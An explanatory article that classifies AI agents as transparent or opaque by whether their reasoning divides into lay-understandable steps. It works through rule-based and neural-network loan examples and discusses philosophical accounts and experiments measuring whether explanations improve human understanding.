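# Transparent and opaque AI agents: classification by whether their reasoning divides into steps a lay person can understand

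## What the classification says

An AI agent is a system that takes in information, chooses among actions and acts on the choice. Examples include a chess program and software that reads a credit application and sends back a refusal. This classification sorts agents by whether a person with no technical training can follow how they reach their decisions. Other classifications sort them by the job they do, whether they learn, or how much they do without asking anyone.

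It rests on a test with two parts. An agent is transparent, or explainable, if

- its reasoning divides into distinct steps (the step condition), and
- explaining those steps to a lay person improves that person's understanding (the understanding condition).

An agent that fails either condition is opaque.

The understanding condition depends on the step condition because it requires an explanation of the agent's own steps. An agent without steps therefore fails both. An agent with steps can still be opaque if there are too many for a lay person to follow or if only a specialist can understand them. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision, so a clear account of steps the agent never took doesn't meet the condition.

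The understanding condition requires only that the lay person understand the agent better than before, not fully. How much better, and how to measure the improvement, are questions for experiments.

### The terms

"Reasoning" means whatever process an agent uses to turn information into a choice, as when a loan program turns an application into an approval or a rejection. The term does not imply that the agent thinks.

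A step is a part of an agent's reasoning that has its own input and output, and someone can state its role in reaching the decision. For example, comparing a loan's monthly repayment with the applicant's income is a step. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) adapts a similar notion from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. On this view, the parts of a system that matter for explaining it are those that a person knows about and can cite to account for another part or for the output.

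A lay person is someone without training in AI or in the technique the agent uses, such as a shop assistant applying for a car loan. A heart surgeon who gets a risk score from a neural network is also a lay person, and so is the patient. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes opacity for developers, for domain experts such as the surgeon, and for non-expert users such as the patient. A model can be a black box to one group and a glass box to another. Testing the same agent on surgeons and on their patients could therefore lead to different classifications, and the definition gives no basis for preferring one.

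Three families of techniques come up often. A rule-based technique applies explicit if-then rules or logical statements to named facts. For example, a program might reject every applicant under eighteen. A statistical technique bases its decisions on quantities estimated from data, such as how often each word appeared in past junk mail in the case of a spam filter. A subsymbolic technique computes with many numbers that do not individually stand for named concepts, as a neural network does when it recognises a face from the brightness of pixels. The last two families overlap. The face-recognising network is both statistical and subsymbolic, while the spam filter is only statistical because each of its numbers belongs to a readable word.

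### One loan agent, built twice

Zednik's running example is a system that assesses loan risk. Loans suit the subject because a refusal matters to the applicant. A bank might want an agent to decide on small personal loans without an employee's involvement. The agent would receive three facts about each applicant: monthly income, the monthly repayment on the loan, and the number of payments missed on other debts in the past two years. It would then approve or refuse the loan and send the applicant a letter with the decision.

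In the rule version, a programmer writes down three rules:

1. If the applicant has missed more than one payment in the past two years, then refuse.
2. If the repayment would take more than a third of the applicant's income, then refuse.
3. If neither of these rules has led to a refusal, then approve.

In the network version, the developers choose the general layout of a neural network and a training procedure, and supply records of several thousand past loans, including whether the borrowers repaid. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit those records reasonably well, without anyone writing down how to decide. For a new applicant, the network multiplies the same three facts by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through several layers of simple units, each of which multiplies and adds again. The final output is a single number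 that estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The agent approves the loan if this estimate is above the bank's cutoff.

The bank can look inside the system. Zednik points out that developers of such systems usually have access to every weight, and that they are often the first to ask for further explanation. They lack an account of what the weights do together.

Suppose both versions refuse the same applicant. With the rule version, a clerk can tell her that the repayment would take more than a third of her income. With the network version, the clerk can tell her the estimate and the cutoff, and could also print out the weights. Comparing the estimate with the cutoff is a step that is easy to explain, but it comes last, and nearly everything that decided her case happened before it. It is harder to say whether that earlier part also divides into steps.

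### Three words with unsettled meanings

"Transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" have no agreed meanings in AI research. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors explicitly separate interpretability from explainability, while others use the words interchangeably or treat the difference as secondary. Of 15 people working in the field who were interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven considered the two words interchangeable. Ten of the 15 took interpretability to mean understanding the model's inner workings, regardless of its output in a given case.

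Authors who distinguish "explainable" from "transparent" do so in different ways. Afroogh and colleagues use "explainable AI" to mean explaining a black box with a second, approximate model or a ranking of which inputs mattered. They call a model "interpretable" only if developers and experts can understand its decision process directly, and they treat transparency as the defining property of such models. They argue that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would not need this kind of explanation. In their usage, then, "explainable" and "transparent" are close to opposites.

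*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) instead makes explainability the goal, defining it as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic. It uses *L* for the learned algorithm and *I* for an interpretation, which is a representation of the logic in *L*. An interpretation is explicit to the extent that the intended user can understand it, and faithful to the extent that its logic resembles that of *L*. Transparency is the special case where the user readily understands *I* and its logic is the same as that of *L* (*I* ≃ *L*). A justification gives reasons for accepting a decision but needn't have any connection with how the agent made it.

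Other schemes have more than two classes. For instance, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes opaque systems from interpretable ones, which users can analyse mathematically, and from comprehensible ones, which output symbols that help a user explain the conclusion.

The two-class test needs only one distinction, so "transparent" and "explainable" both mean here that an agent meets the step condition and the understanding condition. "Interpretable" appears only where an author uses it. Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition of transparency is probably the nearest to this one, since it also requires an account that is both true to the agent and understandable to a person, but it has no separate requirement about steps.

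This usage leaves out two things that people often call transparency. One is openness about how an organisation runs its system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), has a separate category for explanations of that sort. If a bank published its audits and named the official in charge, the network version would still be just as opaque.

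The classification also does not depend on whether outsiders can inspect an agent. If the bank kept its three rules secret, the rule version would still be a transparent agent, though no applicant would benefit. Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity and has different remedies. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) covers both opaque agents and agents that outsiders cannot inspect. The distinction matters little for that paper's purposes, because an observer sees only the behaviour in either case.

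### What the classification is for

The classification is meant to show whether people affected by a decision can check it, contest it or get it corrected. An applicant refused under the missed-payments rule can check the bank's file and discover that it records two missed payments where she missed one. If she was refused under the income rule, she can argue that a third of income is too strict for someone who pays no rent. The bank can then correct the record or make an exception, and decide again. She can raise these objections only because she can identify the fact or rule she disputes, which she could not do if the bank gave her only an estimate of her chance of repaying.

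The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a real case of this kind in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. In explaining the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy.

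The Court held that EU data protection law entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", mainly so that she can state her view and contest the decision. It also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the processing does not excuse a failure to explain it. The judges were interpreting a statute, not classifying agents, but they drew the same distinction as the test. A full list of steps may show that the step condition holds without helping the person reading it understand the decision.

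However, the Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which doesn't require dividing the reasoning into steps. The bank could do this for the network version by changing the applicant's income and running the network again. This kind of explanation also fits the definition in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), which says a system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping such an explanation means knowing what caused an outcome and how changes in the causes go along with changes in the outcome. So people may have some means of contesting the decisions of an agent that the two-part test classes as opaque. The test is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether people can contest a decision.

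The same purpose explains why the test refers to a lay person. Developers also want explanations, so that they can find faults and improve the system, and an explanation may serve them well even if no loan applicant can understand it. Héder describes a draft technical standard, IEEE P7001, that separates users, the general public and experts for this reason, with mathematical methods for experts and plain statements for users. Most loan applicants are not experts. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, apply the point to law, arguing that if the person entitled to ask for an explanation cannot understand it, the system is in practice a black box, even if another developer could understand the explanation.

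### Testing an agent and sorting by technique

In practice, people rarely run the test. They classify agents by technique, calling rule-based agents transparent and statistical or subsymbolic ones opaque. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, states as a general rule that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, with exceptions. Reed and colleagues make a similar division according to how far people can explain a system's decisions. In a rule-based system, each decision follows a single path through a tree of if-then statements that a person can describe. A pattern-matching system such as a neural network induces its output from patterns in the input, and to a non-technologist it "just knows" the answer.

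Sorting an agent by technique predicts how it would do on the test. A regulator could easily make this prediction from a product brochure, and it seems like a good one for small rule sets. But the test is about a particular agent's reasoning, so settling it requires dividing that reasoning into steps and getting some evidence of whether lay people understand them.

Reed and colleagues explain how the prediction can fail. They expect all but the simplest rule-based systems to get their rules from machine learning, for example by combining parts of two rule sets and keeping the new sets that perform better than the originals. Rules produced this way don't follow any human's line of thought, and there may be too many of them, in too much detail, for a person to take in. If the bank replaced its three rules with four thousand of these, each refusal would still follow one path that the clerk could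 print out, so the step condition would hold, but the applicant might learn nothing from reading the whole printout. The prediction can also fail in the other direction, when a statistical model uses only a handful of named quantities.

Some agents fall into both classes when sorted by technique. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes agents in which a symbolic model of a business process governs which activity happens when, a language model weighs the evidence, and a layer between the two checks that the outcome respects formal constraints. An auditor can find out why an activity took place at a certain point from the symbolic trace, which is faithful by construction. To find out how the agent reached its judgment, the auditor has to rely on the language model's written reasoning and on estimates of which evidence mattered, neither of which is guaranteed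 to be faithful. The test of whether reasoning divides into steps a lay person can understand can be applied to the agent as a whole. If the language model's central judgment doesn't divide into such steps, the agent would probably count as opaque, even if the procedure around that judgment is well documented.

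## Dividing an agent's reasoning into steps

Philosophers of science were asking what it takes to divide a computation into steps before the question became prominent in AI. Computer simulations had begun to produce results that no scientist could check line by line, and it was unclear what scientists could still claim to know about how the results came about.

### Humphreys on transparency and opacity

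In 2004 Paul Humphreys proposed that a computer model's transparency depends on whether a person can divide the process between its inputs and outputs into "modular steps, each of which is methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination" (quoted in Greif, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*). A step is modular if someone can examine it by itself, given its inputs and outputs.

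Humphreys needs the words about combination because two steps that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together. Suppose a bank's program rounds incomes down to the nearest 10,000, as a precaution, and then rejects any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant who earns 39,000 and pays 13,000 a year on her debts spends a third of her income on them. The program rounds her income down to 30,000, calculates that she spends 43% of it on debt, and rejects her.

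The step condition is weaker than this because it does not require the steps to be acceptable. An agent that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would meet the condition, since anyone could state its reasoning step, even though that step is unacceptable.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

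Opacity depends on the person, as with the surgeon and the patient, partly because people differ over which elements of a process are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step to accept the theorem, while another finds that step too trivial to write down. A process can also stop being opaque to someone without changing, as when a new clerk learns how the bank's program works. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit by requiring that the person responsible for a decision be able to survey the steps in good time. The two-part test uses a lay person's knowledge as its standard but has no time limit.

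### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a machine-learning model transparent.

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150.
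- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning procedure that produced the model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, they can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

The step condition is closest to Lipton's decomposability, since both depend on whether someone can say what the parts of the reasoning are. Decomposability is stricter because it covers every parameter. It also covers the inputs, so anonymous or heavily processed inputs disqualify a model. For example, a person can't understand the rule "refuse if variable 17 is above 0.4" without knowing what variable 17 is. Lipton also warns that even an intuitive explanation can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

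Simulatability mostly concerns size, which is separate from whether an agent's reasoning divides into steps a lay person can understand. Algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense has no bearing on this step condition either. A bank could get three plain rules from a learning procedure that nobody understands, and the rules would be just as easy to read.

Later authors have kept the three names but not always the meanings. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which would be true of any neural network whose owner published the weights. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, meaning that if you can run a model in your head, you can explain its parts. That doesn't follow from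 Lipton's definitions, because you could run a very small neural network in your head without being able to explain its parts.

### A loan decision by rules and by arithmetic

An applicant earns 36,000 a year, pays 12,000 a year on her debts and has never defaulted. Here is a rule-based loan agent that is small enough to run by hand:

1. If income is at least 30,000 and there is no default, then the applicant is reliable.
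2. If debt payments are under 0.4 of income, then the loan is affordable.
3. If the applicant is reliable and the loan is affordable, then approve. Otherwise refuse.

The applicant earns more than 30,000 and has no default, so she is reliable. Her payments are 0.33 of her income, so the loan is affordable, and the agent approves it.

The network version takes two inputs, her income in units of 100,000 (0.36) and her debt payments as a share of income (0.33). It ignores defaults. Two hidden units, *h1* and *h2*, connect the inputs to the output. Each multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and replaces any negative result with zero.

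- *h1* = max(0, 2 × 0.36 − 0.33) = 0.39
- *h2* = max(0, −0.36 + 3 × 0.33) = 0.63
- output = 1.5 × 0.39 − 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.27

The agent approves if the output is above zero, so it approves her too.

Both versions produce two intermediate results before the decision. In the rule version these are "reliable" and "affordable", and in the network they are 0.39 and 0.63. The network does not apply the same rules. For someone who earns 60,000 and pays 30,000 on debts, the network outputs 0.6 and approves the application, while the rule version refuses it because debt payments take up half of income, which is too much. Anyone with a pocket calculator can work through the network's calculations but may still not know what 0.39 measures.

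### Every program has steps

The network's calculation has steps, as the rule version does. It consists of six multiplications, three additions, two replacements of negative numbers by zero (neither needed for this applicant) and a final comparison. Each of these twelve operations has its own input and output, and its role is easy to state, though only as arithmetic, such as "double the income figure". A network with billions of weights has many more operations of the same kind. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that all of them are explicit and could in theory be printed out.

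A program's basic operations are the same whatever the program is for. A multiplication in a loan program looks exactly like one in a weather forecast, so a reader can't tell from it alone how it contributes to a decision about a loan. Greif notes that computer scientists define an algorithm as a finite sequence of unambiguous, discrete steps, so one might naively expect computer models to be the most transparent models. But if bare operations counted as steps, every program would meet the step condition.

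The condition is just as easy to meet with very large steps. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) observes that a whole simulation can be described as a single computation, or divided by moments in time, by calls to functions in the programming language, or into even smaller steps. Beisbart thinks this creates a dilemma for Humphreys, because the simulation isn't opaque whether the steps are large or small. Large steps are clearly relevant, but there are so few that a scientist can easily know their results. Small steps, such as single additions, are too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

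So having an input and an output can't be enough to make something a step. There are several candidates for what to add.

### Results that mean something

One possible requirement is that someone can say what a step's result means in terms of the task. "Affordable" clearly meets this requirement, but it is less clear whether the hidden units do. *h1* goes up with income and down with the debt share, and *h2* does the reverse. A generous reader might call them "room in the budget" and "strain", and say that the network gives room three times the weight of strain.

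Søgaard defends this kind of reading against philosophers who say that networks are opaque because their hidden units have no inherent meaning. A hidden unit combines inputs, and people combine quantities all the time. Mass, for instance, is volume times density, and using mass in one branch of a small decision tree doesn't make the tree opaque.

I think this comparison is only partly convincing, because people can weigh an object without knowing its volume or density, and they use mass in many other calculations. "Strain" is a label that somebody gave *h2* after looking at the weights, and it has no use outside this network.

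Whether a step is meaningful also depends on who needs the explanation, so equally real ways of dividing up the same system can differ in how useful they are to a given person. Zednik describes what different people need to know about a loan-risk system. A teller has to know that the date-of-birth field takes the year first, and a back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 indicates high risk. Engineers who want to change the system's behaviour need to "look inside" for the variables that connect inputs to outputs. Applicants, in Zednik's view, mostly need to "look out" at the facts about their lives that led to the result.

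If that is right, the step condition may demand something that lay people don't need. The rule version raises no conflict, because its inner step, "income at least 30,000", is a fact about the applicant. A network's inner steps may not be facts of this kind. Zednik imagines a system that has learned categories roughly like "honest" and "foolhardy", and that classes the victim of a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky. If the bank told her only that her investment history had counted against her, she would know a relevant fact, but not that the system treats being defrauded as a sign of recklessness, which is probably what she would most want to dispute. So inner steps can matter to a lay person too, as long as someone can explain them in terms she understands.

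### Results that make a difference

Labels are easy to invent, so a second candidate requirement is that a step must have a causal role that someone can confirm by intervening. The investigator overrides the step's result, lets the rest of the program run and checks whether the decision changes as the label predicts. In the rule version, changing "affordable" to false turns the approval into a refusal. In the network, setting *h1* to zero lowers the output to −0.32, a refusal, while setting *h2* to zero raises it to 0.59. Both results fit the labels "room" and "strain". The same check can identify steps that have no effect on the decision. If the program printed "valued customer" after every approval, changing those words would not change any decision.

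*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this idea into an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. Interventions on the system must have the effects that the simpler description predicts, once someone translates between the two. The paper's example is a circuit that compares two inputs, compares two others, and then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result. A small neural network with eight hidden units carries out this computation. A step need not correspond to a single unit, since the result of the first comparison corresponds to a pair of hidden units, which are equal exactly when the two inputs match.

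Intervention rules out many false descriptions, but more than one description can remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as one likes. They tested this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, using an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The translated models passed every intervention test.

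This is the problem of trivial division again, except that the translation now makes the division trivial. The natural response is to require a simple translation. If it takes a second complicated network to locate "affordable" inside the first, then most of what needed explaining is in the second network. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations became sufficient as training progressed, which is some evidence that simplicity is a good guide. But they know of no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy, so any cutoff would be a matter of judgement. Whether researchers can find meaningful parts in large networks under this restriction is an empirical question.

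### How many steps

A third candidate is a limit on the number of steps, so that a person can hold them in mind. The best argument that the number matters comes from Søgaard, who asks which properties of neural networks make them opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspection why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot tell how the training data led to its parameters. Søgaard takes a small model that people regard as transparent, adds one property at a time and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

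| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Effects don't simply add up in proportion | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Uses internal quantities with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches in some order | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

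Only inference-opacity bears on the step condition. According to Søgaard, size produces it but nonlinearity does not. Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to read, and simple tax systems are nonlinear too because they have thresholds. Size can produce inference-opacity even in models reputed to be transparent. If a program classifies film reviews by counting words, the explanation for a short review might be that eight positive words outweigh four negative ones. For a long enough review, nobody could keep the relevant words in mind. Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits having no proof that size is the only cause.

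The loan network fits the hypothesis. When both hidden units are above zero, its output simplifies to 3.5 times the income figure minus 3 times the debt share, and in all other cases the network makes the same decision as this formula would. So the network approves whenever the debt share is below 7/6 of the income figure. The limit is 42% of income for someone earning 36,000 and 28% for someone earning 24,000. A clerk could explain that people who earn more may commit a larger share of their income to debt. With thousands of hidden units, the same algebra could produce far too many separate cases for anyone to read.

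The step condition needs no limit on the number of steps, because the understanding condition already excludes agents with too many steps for a lay person to follow. Søgaard's definitions are about experts, who can presumably follow more steps than a loan applicant can. How many steps are too many also depends on what one counts. Lipton points out that a decision tree can grow much faster than the path a single case takes through it, and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Søgaard compares shortening a model to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. Some methods can remove 19 of every 20 parameters from a network with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000.

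Even with a limit on the number of steps, someone could describe an agent's reasoning as one big step, such as "The agent estimates whether the applicant will repay." This step is meaningful, has an obvious effect on the decision and is easy to remember, but it doesn't explain how the agent gets from the application to the estimate. A step therefore also needs a procedure that can be stated. For "affordable", the procedure is to divide payments by income and compare the result with 0.4.

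On this reading, an agent meets the step condition if its steps cover the route from input to decision and each step has a result that means something in the task, a confirmed effect on the decision, and a procedure that someone can state. The rule version meets the condition easily. The small network probably does too, although "room" and "strain" are weak labels. Being able to print out a large network's arithmetic is not enough to meet the condition.

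Even a reader who has checked every step may not understand how the steps are connected. Beisbart imagines Susan, a "super-scientist" who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one moment and 1 at the next without grasping that the earlier value helped to cause the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently. A loan applicant with only three rules to read could be in the same position if she couldn't use them to work out the effect of her debt payments rising to 15,000. The rules would then lead to a refusal, although the network would still approve the loan.

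## Testing whether an explanation improves a lay person's understanding

To test whether an applicant can use a loan agent's rules, and not just read them, someone has to show her applications she hasn't seen and ask her what the agent would decide. The idea of judging a machine's explanations by what people can do afterwards goes back to Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer.

### Michie's three criteria

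In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine-learning systems. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise them like this:

- The weak criterion requires a system to predict more accurately as it gets more data.
- The strong criterion also requires it to output what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- The ultra-strong criterion also requires it to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

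The loan network could meet only the weak criterion. A program that learned four thousand rules would also meet the strong criterion, even if nobody could understand them. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, the rules would have to measurably improve a reader's understanding.

That brings the ultra-strong criterion close to the understanding condition, but the criterion concerns learning a task, while the condition concerns understanding an agent. The difference matters only when an agent is sometimes wrong, as loan agents are. Someone who understands a loan agent can predict that it will refuse a particular applicant, even if that applicant would have repaid. An experiment on the understanding condition should therefore compare people's answers with the agent's decisions, not with whether borrowers repaid.

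Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion. They think this was mainly because nobody had a way to measure comprehension.

### A score for comprehension

They modelled their measure on school reading tests, in which a child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some with answers that the text only implies. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the mean accuracy with which its members, "after brief study and without further sight", can use the program to classify new, randomly chosen cases. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites this definition to rebut the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition.

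The cases have to be new because people could answer old ones from memory. But the definition requires people to remember the program itself, which is in some ways stricter than real life, where a loan applicant can keep the bank's letter in front of her.

A comprehensibility score doesn't show how much of the accuracy is due to the explanation. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore define the explanatory effect as a difference:

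*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

Here *C* is the mean accuracy of people who learn from examples alone, and *C*ₑₓ is the mean accuracy of people who get an explanation of what the machine learned from those examples. The explanation is beneficial if *E* is positive and harmful if *E* is negative.

Suppose a bank recruits 200 people with no technical training and divides them at random into two groups of 100. Everyone studies the same 30 past applications and the agent's decisions on them. One group also reads an explanation of the agent's steps. The bank then collects the papers and asks everyone to predict the agent's decisions on 50 new applications.

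The people without the explanation get 30 of 50 right on average, or 60%. If those with the explanation get 39 right (78%), the explanatory effect is 78 − 60 = +18 percentage points, and the explanation is beneficial. If they get 26 right (52%), the effect is 52 − 60 = −8 points, and they would have done better without the explanation.

A difference of 8 points could be due to chance, depending on how many people took part. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/100), or about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten people per group, the standard error would be nearly 7 points, and the result would be weak evidence that the explanation had any effect. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) classifies an effect as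 beneficial or harmful only if it is statistically significant.

Whether an explanation appears to help or hurt also depends on what the comparison group knows. If the agent approves half of all applications, people who have seen nothing will predict about 50% of its decisions correctly by guessing. An explanation that leads to 52% is slightly better than nothing, but worse than thirty examples. The understanding condition requires an improvement but doesn't specify the comparison group. A refused applicant has usually not seen other people's decisions, so a comparison with people who know nothing is closer to her situation. A comparison with people who have seen examples is a better test of whether people learned anything from the steps themselves.

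### Rules that people can use but not discover

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 cognitive science students. The researchers used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples and background facts. The students had to work out what made something "exothermic" in an invented chemistry. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", but the chemistry setting kept students from relying on what they knew about families.

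One group of 22 students first studied examples, tried to write down the rule and took a seven-question test. Only one found the rule, and the researchers excluded that student from the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers. They then read the rules the program had learned, took a second test and averaged 5.24. A separate group of 21 students did an unrelated task, then read the rules and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

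The students who started with examples went from 25% before the explanation to 75% after it, an explanatory effect of +50 points. Comparing their initial 25% with the 62% for students who went straight to the rules gives +37 points. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because nobody in that comparison had already practised on a similar test.

Both figures may still be too high. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, so guessing on those alone should have earned about 2.5 points. An average of 1.76 suggests that many students declined to guess, and some of the gain may have come from students becoming more willing to answer.

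The effect is large enough that this seems unlikely to explain all of it. Evidently, people can't find some rules for themselves but can apply them after reading them. However, all the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. They were not lay people, so the experiment is better evidence that the ultra-strong criterion can be met than that a loan applicant would benefit from reading rules.

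In another experiment in the same paper, 78 students, also with some training in Prolog, read programs that defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor without using those words, and answered seven questions about each. Some of the programs included an intermediate step, the concept "parent", under the meaningless name *p1*. This step shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three.

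In general, an extra step like this didn't make a program easier to understand. It appeared to help only with the great-grandparent relation, when students had no familiar names to go by and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Even that result was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09).

Familiar names did help, and students who recognised a relation did better on it. The 32 who correctly named "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, while the 39 who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Recognition may not have caused the better scores, since students who had worked out the answers may have found it easier to think of the name. Telling students to think of a name before answering made no difference. Still, dividing a loan agent's reasoning into steps may not help a lay person much unless the results of those steps have names she already understands, such as "affordable".

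### How complex a helpful explanation can be

Ai and colleagues looked for harm as well as benefit, using a program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses. In the program's strategy, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The strategy covers three kinds of position:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
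- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and then win in two from there.

Trials with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online crowdworkers found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the children had more information than they could take in. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

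The main comparison involved 58 crowdworkers, 29 in each group. All answered 15 questions, practised on further positions, found out which moves were correct, and then answered another 15 questions. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures of why the correct move worked and why the alternative failed.

The explanations were all correct, but they helped only on positions with a win in two moves, where the group with explanations did better than the group without (*p* = 0.028). They made no difference on positions with a win in one. On positions with a win in three, the two groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse after reading them (*p* = 0.005).

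To account for this, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. One limits the size of the strategy, which they measure by how many different sets of rules a learner might have to consider. For *n* rules, this number is *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ, where *m* is the number of rule templates, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible sets by 4 × 2³ = 32.

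Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written accounts of their strategies that the crowdworkers could manage two rules and a small group of students could manage four. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven needed for the strategy for winning in three give 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation above the limit does harm, because people learn only part of it and then make mistakes.

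The other limit is the effort of applying the strategy, which they measure by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind along the way. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square, and working out a single possible move takes 34. An explanation can help only if it makes the task take less effort than it would with only basic knowledge of the game. Counting pairs reduces the effort of winning in two moves because the player doesn't have to look ahead. It can't reduce the effort of winning in one move, because the player has to look for a completed line in any case.

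The window fits the results, but the experiment was a weak test of it, because the estimate of how many rules people can manage came from the same experiment as the harm it is supposed to explain. It's also unclear why the number of possible strategies should matter to somebody who has just read the right one. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possibilities, much as their program does, but people may not learn from an explanation that way.

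The harm matters more for the classification than the theory about it. Each step in the win-in-three strategy is easy to state, so an agent can meet the step condition and still fail the understanding condition. Because a single program produced a benefit, no effect and harm, the verdict on it depends on which positions the tester chooses. If the tester pooled all the positions, the benefit and the harm might cancel out.

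### What people have learned beforehand

Teaching a long explanation in parts may help. In 2022 Ai and colleagues tried this with a sorting task, in which participants ordered pictures of fruit by weight using only a balance that compared two at a time. Merge sort does this efficiently by repeatedly combining short ordered rows into longer ones.

The researchers analysed the results of 79 crowdworkers in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned to merge rows before learning to sort, and the other two learned to sort first. In each pair, one group received explanations of merging and the other saw only whether its answers were right. The score for each answer depended on how closely it matched the correct order.

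People who had learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (*p* = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, but with 20 people per group the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The benefit of learning merging first may come partly from timing. The sorting test came last for everybody, so people who learned merging first took it straight after practising sorting. The others learned merging in between, so they had more time to forget what they had learned about sorting. Ai and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule this out.

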